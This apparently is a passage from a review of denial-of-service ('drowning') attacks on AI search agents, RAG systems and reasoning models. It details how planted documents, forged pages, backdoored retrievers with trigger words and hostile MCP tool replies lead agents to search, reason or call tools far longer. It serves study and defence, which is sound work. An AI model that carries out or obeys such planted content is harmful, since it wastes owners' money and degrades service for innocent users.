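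Researchers then moved the harmful text out of the user's input. Gu and colleagues describe RA-ICA, an attack that adds documents to the collection a RAG system draws on and increases its token use by up to 13.1 times without degrading the answers. The text reaches the model much as it does in a drowning attack, but it causes longer output rather than more searching.

Two cases outside language models work more like search. The first is the tracker in a self-driving car, which follows objects from one camera image to the next. The SlowTrack attack fills the images with false objects, and in one test the tracker's list grew from about 20 objects to 1,678. A limit of 500 objects per image did not stop the attack, because false objects from earlier images stayed on the list. A search agent has the same weakness if its owner limits the number of results per search but lets the list of open leads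 grow.

The second case, AESOP, targets systems in which the output of one model determines which models run next. On the same inputs, it increased computation by 2,407 times, while the best attack on a single model increased it by 117 times. When the researchers added buffers and filters, the system either almost stopped or discarded 96.7% of its data. The extra computation came from the path the work took through the system, as in a drowning attack, although this system followed fixed rules instead of generating text to determine whether to continue.

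Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work Gu and colleagues discuss, independently tested four attacks on object detectors and found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector. A large amplification factor measured on one model in one configuration may therefore not apply to a search agent with a different model or limit.

### Is a drowning attack just a missing quota?

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks that drain an agent's tokens are ordinary denial of service on a system without limits. They compare agents with operating systems, using a list of 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks. An operating system can cap the memory, processor time and number of open files that a program uses. For agents, they found no counterpart to any of the six mechanisms for resource accounting, including a quota on tokens. In their view, defending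 against these attacks requires adding the missing resource accounting but no new theory.

Their evidence that the quotas are missing is limited. Their experiments on three coding agents did not test the six accounting mechanisms. For these they relied on documentation and published research, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. They did not study agents that search company documents, and did not measure how often attacks succeed. Owners can also set limits in the software around an agent, which a survey of the products would not reveal.

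The argument about the remedy is stronger. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will finish. Operating systems can still limit a program's processor time without understanding what the program does. Similarly, a limit on search rounds can stop an agent without judging whether the question is an attack. Li and colleagues add that the limit must be outside the model, because hostile text can override an instruction in the prompt.

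Older attacks also show that a limit should apply before the heavy computation. One object detector in the survey by Gu and colleagues had a cap on the number of objects it reported. Lowering the cap from 300 to 10 made the output look almost normal under attack, but the detector did as much work as before because the software applied the cap after the compute-heavy comparisons. A cap on an agent's rounds, unlike a cap on the length of its answer, prevents the extra work.

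Li and colleagues concede that tokens are unlike other computing resources because they are also money, and they say that no operating-system limit covers the financial loss. This is partly wrong, because computer centres in the 1960s and 1970s charged customers for time on shared mainframes and could cancel a job that exceeded its allotted time. The more important difference is that an operating system can often deal with a runaway program by slowing it down and giving the processor to other programs. Slowing an agent down gives its owner time to notice but does not make the run cheaper, because the owner still pays for every token.

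Quotas can therefore be used for search agents too, with the trade-off described in the previous section. A stricter quota limits the resources an attack can use up, but it also cuts off more long, legitimate searches. The exact repairs cannot be used, because users sometimes want a long search. Programmers could replace a bad hash function because the new one gave the same results faster and nobody benefited from slow storage.

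XML parsers and GraphQL servers can also calculate, from the formal grammar of the input, how far a request will expand. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates a hostile question from a hard one. An auditor and an attacker could type the same words about the same missing contract, and a filter that read only the question would treat them alike. The amount of work a question causes also depends on what the store contains, which the filter has no information about. Gu and colleagues see the same difficulty in setting limits on a model's reasoning. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but nobody knows how hard the next legitimate question will be.

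Choosing a hash function secretly at random helped protect hash tables because the colliding strings worked only against one function. Similar randomization would probably help search agents less, since a request for something that does not exist could mislead any agent that treats it as real. Switching to another model might change how long the agent searches, but it would not remove the cause.

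Some parts of a search agent allow more exact fixes. Its software can detect a repeated query, much as a crawler detects that two addresses lead to the same page, and a database can reject a query that is certain to be too large. These fixes apply to individual steps, and the model still determines whether the search continues.

Another old defence is to make the sender's computer solve a small puzzle before the server handles each request, which uses some of the sender's processing time. Crosby and Wallach thought this reasonable for work that unavoidably takes a lot of computation, such as decryption, but not when the real fault is a poor algorithm. By that test it suits search agents, and a fee or a personal quota would have the same effect. These defences fail when the attacker has planted a document, because the burden then falls on the innocent user who asks the question.

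| Attack | Trigger | Resource consumed | How the attacker finds the worst case | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-table collisions | Many items with the same hash | Processor time | Calculates it from the known hash function | Secret random hash function; limits on table size |
| Regular expressions | Text that almost matches a badly built pattern | Processor time | Analyses the pattern | Matching method without backtracking |
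| XML entities | Definitions that refer to each other | Memory and processor time | Writes it directly from the rules of the format | Ban on custom entities; limit on expansion |
| GraphQL and SQL queries | Deep nesting or very large joins | Database time and memory | Reads the data structure and multiplies | Cost check before running; time limit |
| Crawler trap | Links that never run out | Bandwidth, storage and crawling time | Generates a new link on every page | Limits per site; detection of duplicates |
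| Denial of wallet in the cloud | Many billable requests | Money | Looks for the requests that cost most | Quotas, spending alerts and limits on simultaneous runs |
| Sponge examples | Input that makes a model do more work | Energy and processing time | Tries many inputs and measures the cost | Limits on output and computation; no exact repair |
| Drowning attack | Question, document or tool reply that makes more searching seem worthwhile | Tokens, search calls, time and money | Reasons about what would keep the agent unsure, or tests many inputs | Budget outside the model; no exact repair |

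## Experiments in which the user's own question is the attack

Researchers have tested whether a user can exhaust an AI system's resources with just a typed question. Only some of these experiments involve an agent that can search. The others measure how much text a model writes in reply to one prompt, and a model can write 20,000 tokens without searching. None of the experiments counted search rounds directly. The closest measures are the number of tool calls, which includes operations other than searches, and the total number of tokens, which rises with both the number of rounds and the length of each.

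### The same question by a longer route

Li and Wang (2026), in *Sponge Tool Attack*, rewrote questions so that an agent would make more tool calls before answering. Their attacker can send questions to the agent and see which tools it has and how it uses them, but cannot change the model, the tools or the surrounding software. *Beyond Max Tokens* assumes an attacker with more access, who puts the attack in the tools' replies. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, the rewritten question has to look harmless and keep its original meaning, so Li and Wang rule out blunt commands, such as an order to repeat an action many times.

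In preparation for the attack, a small language model wrote variants of 17 sample questions over 15 rounds, guided by feedback on which variants had caused more calls without straying from the original question. The model then summarised the successful variants as general rewriting patterns. For each new question, the model chose a pattern and rewrote the question once. The preparation took at most 272 runs of the target agent, which a single person could afford.

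The test set contained 1,775 questions from 13 benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, image puzzles and general research. The agent had two to five tools for each benchmark, from a set of 12 that included web search, Wikipedia, a Python interpreter and programs that describe images. Its software stopped any run that reached 15 tool calls, or 40 in a second set of tests. Li and Wang treat this limit as a normal part of the system and do not assume that the attacker knows it.

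| Model | Extra calls per question, limit of 15 | Extra calls per question, limit of 40 | Rise in share of runs reaching 15 (points) | Rise in share of runs reaching 40 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.36 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.85 | 1.44 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.38 | 0.88 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.33 | 3.57 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.03 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
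| GPT-4o mini | 2.13 | 1.65 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

Questions took one to three extra calls on average, but the increase differed widely between questions. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of runs that reached the limit of 15 calls rose by 26.5 percentage points. If these additional runs had previously taken two calls each, they alone would add about 3.5 calls to the average, slightly more than the whole measured rise. Most other questions therefore probably took about as many calls as before. By the same calculation, such runs account for less than half of Gemma's rise, so its extra calls were spread more evenly.

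The tests with a limit of 40 matter most for drowning, because they could show whether an attacked agent eventually stops by itself. The attack pushed almost as many runs to 40 calls as to 15, which suggests that most runs that passed 15 did not stop on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the average for Qwen2-VL-7B, which rose by only 3.57 calls. If 24% of its runs had gone from two calls to 40, the average would have risen by about nine. The runs that reached 40 may already have been long before the attack, or other questions may have taken fewer calls than before. Li and Wang do not explain the discrepancy, and conclude only that the attack works about equally well under both limits.

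The attack reduced the accuracy of the answers only slightly, if at all. Li and Wang measured accuracy for two models in four agent frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to its tools. The change ranged from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. With GPT-4o mini in the default framework, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 51.2%. The attack therefore usually delayed the answer without preventing it, so most of these runs are borderline cases of drowning.

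The study counts calls to all tools together, so it is unclear how many of the extra calls were searches. On a map-colouring puzzle, the agent went from one call to 15, although none of its three tools could search. It also went from one call to 15 on a science question, where it had a Wikipedia search tool and a general problem-solving tool. With GPT-4.1 nano, the attack changed which tools the agent used, mostly in the middle and late stages of a run. Part of that change was a swap between a Google search tool and a search tool for scientific papers, so it does not show that the agent searched more overall.

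The rewrites also added tasks to the questions. The patterns that Li and Wang publish add requests to check the answer against a rule or to complete steps in a fixed order. The science question kept its text and all ten options but gained instructions to identify the answer, compare it with reference material and check it against the question. Some of the extra calls are simply the work that these additions require. The software that scored similarity compares the overall meaning of two texts, so a few added lines have little effect on the score of a long question. In one published example, the model that judged the rewrites generated a comment that the new version did not completely preserve the original intent.

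Li and Wang report no comparison with harmless rewording, which would have shown how much the number of calls varies without an attack. They also excluded questions that reached the limit before the attack, because those runs could not get any longer. This removes questions that reached the limit by chance in the first run but counts any that reached it by chance in the second as effects of the attack. This selection could exaggerate the smaller increases, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 26 points.

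Patterns prepared on GPT-4o mini or Gemma worked nearly as well on Qwen2-VL-7B, whereas the attacks on object detectors in the previous section did not transfer between versions of the same detector. A request for more checking works through its meaning, so any model that understands the request can follow it.

The evidence is weaker for Li and Wang's claim that the attack becomes stronger in more capable frameworks. For Qwen2-VL-7B, their combined score for extra calls and similarity rose steadily with the framework's accuracy, from 2.17 to 2.99. But for GPT-4o mini, the score was highest in the second-least accurate framework.

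All six models are small or inexpensive, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. The questions come from benchmarks and have known answers. Many are multiple choice, and the agent could often answer them with one call. An employee's question about several years of company records would give an agent far more to look through, with or without an attack.

### Requests that drain a data agent

Wang and colleagues tested agents that analyse business databases, a setting closer to a company's data lake. The agents were four open-source systems and two production cloud services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery. For each of 14 attack techniques, the researchers prepared 25 inputs fitted to the tables and columns of particular databases. They ran 3,075 tests in total, including repeat runs on other language models.

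Ten of the techniques try to make the agent break a rule or give a wrong answer. The other four target availability by using up tokens or running time:

- **High-cost query:** a request that leads the agent to run one enormous database operation.
- **Cross-engine validation:** a request to compute a result in both SQL and Python and reconcile every difference.
- **Low-value branches:** a request with many lines of investigation that are unlikely to be useful.
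- **Circular search:** a request that leads the agent back to searches it has already made.

An availability attack counted as a success if the run used more than five times the tokens or time of an ordinary task on the same database and system. Each success rate in the table comes from 25 tests, so one test changes the rate by four percentage points.

| Technique | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA | Databricks | BigQuery |
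|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost query | 4% | 32% | 60% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Cross-engine validation | 12% | 20% | 12% | 16% | 40% | not tested |
| Low-value branches | 4% | 28% | 68% | 48% | 76% | 16% |
| Circular search | 0% | 56% | 24% | 52% | 80% | 0% |

The two techniques that match a drowning attack, low-value branches and circular search, succeeded in about half of the tests or more on several systems. Some runs went far beyond the threshold. Low-value branches multiplied tokens or time by at least 10 in 40% of tests on both DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA, and by at least 20 in 8% of tests on DeepAnalyze and 20% on LAMBDA. Success rates were low on DataInterpreter because it often failed to connect the task to the database at all, so the attack could not take effect. The low rates therefore don't show that it was well protected.

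High-cost queries slowed agents down without making them search more. On LAMBDA they multiplied running time by 46 on average, and eight of the 25 runs exceeded the half-hour limit. LAMBDA could not cancel a database query once it was running. In one case the agent tried to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, and then stopped responding for 30 minutes. A limit on search rounds would not have helped, because the agent was waiting for a single query to finish.

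Five of the six techniques for making Databricks break rules never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded in 4% of tests. In many of the failed attempts, the agent cited the policy it had to follow. Such policies do not protect availability, because a request for a very thorough analysis does not break them. Wang and colleagues point out that owners normally want a data agent to explore broadly, verify its work and refine it repeatedly.

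The figures for the two cloud services, Databricks and BigQuery, are less certain than the others. Success is judged by a ratio of tokens or time, which Wang and colleagues say they could measure only on the open-source systems. They do not explain how they judged availability attacks on the cloud services. The study's highest success rate for an availability attack, 80% for circular search on Databricks, is also one of the hardest to check. Wang and colleagues conclude that both services remain exposed to most of the availability techniques, but BigQuery's rates of 0%, 12% and 16% only weakly support that. The researchers also avoided exhausting quotas on the commercial services, so the tests do not show how large a bill an attacker could cause.

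Even on the open-source systems, a fivefold rise in tokens can come from much less than a fivefold rise in searches. With the token sizes from the theory section, the total grows with the square of the number of rounds, so an agent that normally takes five rounds would pass the threshold at 12. Longer replies or larger query results could produce the same rise with no extra rounds. The baseline is also an ordinary task on the same database rather than the same request with the attack removed. A request to investigate twenty possibilities takes more work than a typical question, even when an honest analyst sends it.

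The attacks' success depended heavily on the language model. Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on DB-GPT with three other models. Averaged over the four availability techniques, the success rate fell from 34% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 11% with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Circular search succeeded in 56% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 but in 8% or fewer with the other models. Low-value branches still succeeded in 32% of tests with GPT-5.2 and 20% with Claude. A model that detects its own repetition may still follow a long list of new leads that all look reasonable. These results suggest that experiments on weaker models, such as those in the study by Li and Wang, overstate the danger of simple loops.

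The databases came from a benchmark of 100 business scenarios, and each was a single SQLite file containing all its tables. Some tables were very large, but the agents did not have to search through millions of poorly labelled files. The experiment therefore leaves out the feature of a data lake that gives an honest agent the most reason to keep looking.

### Long reasoning and long output without a search

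Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider has to compute every token of it. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short, readable puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible, and tested them on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. With the most effective version, the models produced an average of 18,759 tokens per prompt, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. The attack lengthened only the models' reasoning and answers, and involved no searching.

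Difficult honest questions, taken from a 2024 American mathematics competition, produced 11,926 tokens on average, and the attack produced only about 1.6 times as many. Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 287 for their shortest prompts. This ratio is output length divided by input length, so it is not comparable with the amplification factor for a search agent.

To estimate the harm to other users, Liu and colleagues simulated a server with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per reply. When 10% of the requests were attacks, the attacks took up 64% of the computing time, and the server completed half as many ordinary requests per minute. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the attacks took up 27% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the simulated server handled one request at a time and all the ordinary requests were simple factual questions.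 A real server usually processes many requests together, and some of its ordinary requests are long.

In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested plain requests that needed no training or automated search. The nine types include demands for a fixed, very large number of items, endless stories, full texts of old books, and layers of detail about each item in a list. They sent 100 prompts of each type to nine models, four times each, and capped replies at 5,000 tokens. All nine models gave longer replies to these prompts than to ordinary conversation. Replies to demands for a stated length, and to inputs that take many tokens to write out, reached the limit most often. In many of these cases the user had asked for a long text, so the length came from the request rather than a misjudgement by the model.

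One of the nine types asks for "all" items in a huge category, much like a demand for complete search results. Models refused between 45% and 93% of these requests, usually in a short reply, but at most 10% of requests for endless text. A chat model can immediately identify a list with billions of entries as too long to write out. A search agent given the same kind of request can at least begin, because it has a tool that returns more items with each call. The low-value branches in Wang and colleagues' work suggest that agents often do begin. Feiglin and colleagues did not test agents with tools or systems that retrieve documents, and they list this as a limitation.

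The results for reasoning and output do not carry over to search, because a different decision ends the process. A model writing a reply stops when it produces an end marker, while a search agent stops when it judges that another search is unnecessary, and new information from each search can change that judgment. A puzzle that leads to 20,000 tokens of reasoning might delay an agent's first query without affecting how many queries follow. It could even reduce them, if the agent used up its token budget before it had searched much.

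The effects can also combine. If an agent spends 20,000 tokens on reasoning per round, 20 rounds produce 400,000 reasoning tokens in addition to the search results. The agent's software might also resend earlier reasoning with the history, which would make every later round process more tokens. These experiments do not show whether one prompt can cause both long reasoning and many searches.

### Which beliefs the successful questions changed

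In the stopping model, an attacker can make an item seem certain to exist, make failed searches seem uninformative, make completeness seem essential, or hide how many resources further searching would use. The experiments give the most support to the third method. Li and Wang rewrote questions to request more checking, and the low-value branches were requests to investigate many possibilities. Both kinds of request changed what counted as finished, so the agents did more work.

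None of the experiments isolates the effect of certainty about a missing item, which is the largest effect in the model. The benchmark questions have answers, and none of the four availability techniques depends on something that does not exist. The closest parallel is in Liu and colleagues' initial training examples, which included puzzles with contradictory conditions. More reasoning cannot solve such a puzzle, just as more searching cannot find a contract that nobody signed. However, Liu and colleagues do not report results for these puzzles separately. A simple test would be to ask the same agent for a document that is in the store and for one that is not, and compare the number of rounds.

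Cross-engine validation was meant to keep the agent from learning anything from each failed attempt, but it succeeded in only 12% to 20% of tests on the open-source systems. The model assumes that the agent will try to settle the question, and these agents often did not try.

High-cost queries exploit hidden resource use, but within a single operation. Circular search does not fit the model well, because a searcher who remembers past failures has no reason to repeat a search that always gives the same result. An agent that repeats one has either lost track of its earlier work or failed to use it. This may be why circular search was much less effective with three of the four language models, while low-value branches still worked with two of those three.

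### Why a plausible question is hard to filter

Some attacks on language models use strings that no ordinary user would type. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used automated search to find prompts of three to seven word-like tokens that delay the end marker of a small model, Phi-3. They also trained a second attacker to write longer prefixes, and in 46% of its trials the model was still writing when it reached the output limit. The vocabulary is largely ordinary English, but the words don't have to form a sentence. As with the other output attacks, the model did no searching.

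Filters can detect text of this kind by measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. Unrelated words have high perplexity, but a well-written question has low perplexity even if its author is hostile. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with the language model GPT-4o, which judged whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. The combination caught every prompt from Engorgio, an older attack that produces gibberish, but only 0.2% of the short puzzles from Liu and colleagues' own attack.

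The same filter caught all the prompts from AutoDoS, another older attack, even though they are written in ordinary language. They averaged more than 5,000 tokens, compared with 375 for the puzzles in this test, and a prompt of that length gives a filter much more to recognise. An attacker therefore does best with a short, fluent question, and questions to a search agent can easily be both.

Attackers also have less reason to use gibberish against a search agent. Gibberish works by disturbing how a model predicts its next token, including the token that ends its output. The decision to search again depends more on how the agent interprets the user's request, which an attacker can influence with ordinary language.

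Liu and colleagues' results show that a filter can do little when attacks resemble difficult honest work. When they added a check on the first 2,000 tokens of each reply, the combined system flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.1% of the genuine competition problems. The figure for the genuine problems is rough, because the 2024 competition had only 30 of them. If it is about right, and one question in a thousand is an attack, a service whose users ask equally difficult questions would get nearly 700 false alarms for every attack it caught.

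## Experiments in which documents or tool replies carry the attack

When a document or a tool reply carries the attack, the person asking the question is not the attacker, so limits on individual accounts do little to stop it. One planted file can affect every run that retrieves it, but the attacker must first get an agent to retrieve it.

### Getting a planted page read

The best figures for this step come from WARP, an attack that targets what research agents write, not how long they search. As Luo and colleagues describe it in their survey, WARP changes about 13 words on one popular page that users can edit. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. The attacker does not know what people will ask, but picks a page that search engines already rank highly.

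A company's data lake could be easier to attack in this way because it may hold only a few files on a given subject, which makes a search more likely to return a planted one. It could also be harder to attack, since fewer people ask about that subject and the attacker needs some way to get a file into the store.

Most of the experiments below start after this step, with the researchers putting the attack text into a page the agent was already reading, its search results, or a tool it had chosen. A success rate of 87% therefore means that the attack worked in 87% of the runs it reached. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded tested poisoned content from start to finish on a commercial product.

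### Documents that lengthen reasoning

Gu and colleagues distinguish the computation an attack inflates from the channel that delivers the attack. A retrieved document is one such channel. It can lead to more searches, but several attacks use it to make a model reason or write for longer instead.

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that shop online, handle email or run commands on a computer, with 50 tasks in each setting. A short text in something the agent reads, such as a product page, leads it to open another page that the attacker controls. That page contains a long reasoning problem that seems relevant to the task and instructions to reason at length. The agent's software resends its history at every step, so the instructions also affect later steps. The attacker keeps the text on the product page short because agents often cut or summarise cluttered web pages,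 which could remove part of a long problem.

The table gives the results for the shopping agent. An attack succeeded if the agent opened the attacker's page and took up the problem.

| Model | Attacker's access to the model | Success | Reasoning tokens | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Full | 87% | 9.7 times as many | 30 to 325 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Full | 85% | 9.1 times as many | 28 to 310 seconds |
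| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Requests and replies only | 48% | 5.1 times as many | 18 to 170 seconds |

The agents completed their tasks about as accurately as before. The email and command-line agents slowed down by similar amounts but were somewhat harder to attack. The attack's success rate fell to 32% against the command-line agent on GPT-3.5.

With LLaMA, the time per task rose by a factor of 10.8, so the longer reasoning explains almost all of the delay. With GPT-3.5, it rose by a factor of 9.4, nearly twice the increase in reasoning tokens. Extra tool calls or slow replies from OpenAI's servers could explain the difference, but Li, Mu and colleagues do not report the number of calls.

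By default they tuned the attack separately for each task, which someone planting a document usually cannot do. When they tuned the short text on one shopping task and tried it on 50 others, success fell from 87% to 31% with LLaMA and from 48% to 19% with GPT-3.5. If agents retrieved the planted text as often as they retrieved WARP's page, the attack would work in about 18% to 24% of runs with LLaMA and 11% to 14% with GPT-3.5. These estimates are rough because they combine results from two attacks.

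Some of the success rates also look optimistic. For the shopping agent with LLaMA, the short text worked in 93% to 95% of the main tests. In separate tests that compared the complete attack with simpler versions, the complete version succeeded only 74%, 82% and 90% of the time. Li, Mu and colleagues do not explain why these figures differ.

Tuning the attack costs more than the victim would lose from a few successful runs. For the shopping agent with GPT-3.5, tuning the short text cost $9.75. Tuning the reasoning problem took 900 trial runs and almost 20 million tokens, which adds $10 to $29 at the same prices. Each trial run used about 21,000 tokens, or one to three cents' worth. The attacker would therefore need roughly 1,200 to 1,900 successful runs before the victim's bill exceeded the cost of the tuning. This makes the attack an inefficient way to raise the victim's bill on a cheap model,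 though it delays users from the first run.

OverThink, the attack with decoy problems from the first section, works in a similar way but needs no second page. When Li, Mu and colleagues put OverThink's decoys on the page their agents opened, the agents produced 3.3 to 11.2 times as many reasoning tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the decoys in the user's question instead, and the output was 1.5 to 34 times as long, depending on the model and the test set. RA-ICA, the attack on RAG systems described earlier, had an effect of the same order of magnitude.

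None of these figures is a count of searches. OTora requires only one additional search step, the visit to the attacker's page, and OverThink and RA-ICA require none. The experiments show that a document can make an innocent person's question expensive to answer, but not that it can keep an agent searching.

### A retriever that returns the wrong passages

The retriever ranks documents for a query and passes the best few to the agent. Training a retriever is expensive, so many developers download a finished one from a public site. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested what happens if an attacker supplies that retriever. The attack leaves the documents and the agent's own model unchanged, so a company could check every file in its store and find nothing wrong. This is the only experiment in this section that counted search rounds.

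The corrupted retriever works normally until a question contains a trigger, which can be an ordinary word such as "author", so users can set off the attack by accident. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for a related attack meant to produce wrong answers, using 90 unmodified questions that contained the word. The trigger stays active throughout the search because this system sends the original question to the retriever with each new query. If an agent sent only its new query, the trigger word might disappear after the first round.

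To prolong searches, Xu and colleagues used records of earlier runs to estimate which passages tend to come just before an agent stops. They then trained the retriever to favour other passages whenever it detected the trigger. The agent still decides when to stop, but it sees little of the evidence that normally leads it to do so.

The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The software allowed up to 100 search rounds. The table compares results with and without the trigger for the strongest of three versions of the attack, using the same corrupted retriever in both cases.

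| Measure | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average search rounds | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Longest search, in rounds | 27 | 33 | 15 | 27 |
| Average tokens in the final transcript | 1,482 | 2,683 | 1,034 | 1,931 |
| Exactly correct answers | 44.1% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

The attack added an average of 1.7 rounds to the HotpotQA questions and 1.3 to the TriviaQA questions, mostly by making short searches slightly longer. The agent always stopped well before the software's limit of 100 rounds. A few searches were already long without the trigger, and the longest HotpotQA search grew only from 27 rounds to 33. The weaker versions of the attack increased the number of rounds by 16% to 72%.

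The bill would rise by more than the token counts suggest, because the counts measure the transcript's length at the end of the run, while a provider usually charges for the earlier text again in every round. The average time per question rose by 80% on HotpotQA and 126% on TriviaQA, but the server was handling many questions at once, so a single user might not see the same delay.

A simpler attack in the same study suggests that irrelevant results alone account for much of the effect. Xu and colleagues trained another retriever to return the same page, about Pavia Cathedral, for every question containing the trigger. The page ranked first in more than 99.7% of search rounds. Searches became 0.8 to 0.95 rounds longer on average, although this retriever was not trained to prolong them. The questions and settings differed from those of the main test, so the comparison is approximate.

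The agent received a useless page about an Italian cathedral in every round, and after about three rounds it answered anyway. Asked who influenced a certain painter, it named Bramante, an architect whose name appears on that page. The searcher in the theory section could reasonably have continued for ten rounds or more, but this agent settled for poor evidence much sooner. Against this agent, an attack that relies on persistence would often produce a wrong answer instead of a large bill.

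This may not apply to agents that write long reports. The test questions have short answers, and the agent normally needed only one or two searches. A deep research agent that routinely makes 50 searches already continues for longer, and it has less reason to stop if its owner tells it to be thorough.

### Contradictory pages and refusals

A contradiction that never resolves could keep an agent searching or make it give up. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents gave up. For each question, a language model chose a deception strategy and wrote a forged web page. The test software added the page to the agent's search results and ranked it with the real pages.

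The strategies improved over three generations. After each generation, the attacking system compared runs where a strategy had worked with runs where it had failed, and wrote new strategies based on the differences. One early strategy just planted conflicting accounts. A later version made it look as if several independent sources agreed on a false fact.

The tests used five language models and three question sets. Each set supplied 100 questions that required facts from several pages. Another language model read each run and recorded whether the agent refused to answer because it could not reconcile the forged page with the real ones. In the first generation, before the agents had received any warning, they refused to answer 48% of the questions on average. Two older attacks led to refusals on 12% and 5% of questions. Across all three generations, the refusal rate under the new attack ranged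 from 12% to 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the warnings the agent had received.

Warnings did not reliably prevent refusals. When Wang, Liu and colleagues described the current attack strategies in the agents' instructions, the average refusal rate in the first generation fell only from 48% to 44%. The effect varied widely between models. On HotpotQA questions, GLM-5.1's refusal rate fell from 57% to 13%, and most of its answers were then correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted fewer forgeries after the warning, but its refusal rate rose from 65% to 82% and its accuracy remained at 11%.

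The study did not count searches, so its results do not distinguish an agent that refuses after two searches from one that refuses after fifty. Only the second would use a lot of resources. Because a refusal also ends the run, the results show that contradictory pages can deprive users of an answer, but not that they make agents search longer.

The attacker also had two advantages that most real attackers lack. It saw each question before writing the page, and the software placed the page directly among the search results. A page written months earlier for questions the attacker had to guess would probably contradict fewer of the facts the agent needed.

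### Tool replies that postpone the result

An attacker who controls a tool can withhold a result until the agent has called the tool several times. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues built this attack for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker runs an MCP server, the program that offers the tool and sends its replies. The attacker can edit the tool's description and messages but cannot change the agent, its model or the user's question.

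A run proceeds as follows:

1. The agent decides, as it normally would, that it needs the tool, and calls it.
2. The reply states that the work is still in progress and asks for another call, with the next step number and a long list of numbers written out in full.
3. If the agent shortens the list, the reply asks it to repeat the step.
4. After a set number of steps, the tool returns the result that an honest tool would have returned at once.

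The step numbers make the repeated calls look like progress through an ordinary procedure. In terms of the stopping model, each reply is evidence that the item exists and that another call will bring the agent closer to it. This evidence is accurate, because the tool does eventually deliver the result. The list has no use in the task, but the model has to generate every number in it.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 tasks from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Every task needed only one tool. They used an automated search to improve the wording of the tool's messages, and set the attack to six calls. Depending on the model and the collection, average output ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens in normal runs and from 57,255 to 90,298 in attacked runs.

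The largest increase was 658 times, for Mistral Large on the BFCL tasks, where output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest was 65.5 times, and the median of the 12 combinations of model and task collection was about 244. The size of the increase depends on the length of the normal run as well as the attacked one. Seed-32B produced the longest attacked runs, at 90,298 tokens, but its increase was only 95 times because its normal runs were also longer.

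Most of the growth came from longer calls rather than more calls. If a normal run makes one call, making six accounts for a factor of six, so the text per call must have grown by a factor of about 41 in the median case. The model could write at most 16,384 tokens per call, or about 98,000 over six calls, and the average attacked run used between 58% and 92% of that amount. The results therefore depend heavily on the attacker's choice of six calls and the cap on output per call.

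The 658-fold figure also counts only output tokens, and an owner's bill would usually rise by less. Suppose the agent starts each run with 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and the provider charges five times as much for output as for input. A normal Mistral run with two model calls would then cost as much as about 4,400 input tokens. The attacked run, including the lists that the agent resends at each step, would cost as much as about 500,000, or roughly 110 times more.

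The agent usually completed its task despite the attack. Between 76% and 96% of attacked runs both followed the tool's procedure and reached the right result, while 84% to 100% of normal runs reached the right result. The gap was sometimes wide, as on BFCL, where a LLaMA model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning reached the right result in 95.4% of normal runs but met both conditions in only 76.3% of attacked runs.

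The automated search was useful but not essential. With messages the researchers wrote by hand, the attack produced about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per task and succeeded on 50% to 88% of tasks, so an attacker who controls a tool would not need much technical skill. When the researchers instead repeated OverThink's decoys over six calls to a tool the attacker did not control, the agents produced at most about 15,000 tokens. Control over the tool's replies made a much larger difference than the number of calls.

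The attacks also slowed other users' work on the same machine. When the researchers ran 25 attacked tasks at a time on a machine with eight graphics processors, the speed of ordinary work fell by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. Attacked runs also used 35% to 74% of the memory that the server uses to hold text during processing, compared with less than 1% in most normal runs. A company that runs its own models could therefore face slow service even if its bill does not rise.

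These experiments all ran in a simulator that returned placeholder data instead of contacting real services. Each agent had only one tool, so it could not switch if that tool seemed slow. A search agent with three search services might abandon the one that kept requiring more calls. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with several tools and longer tasks.

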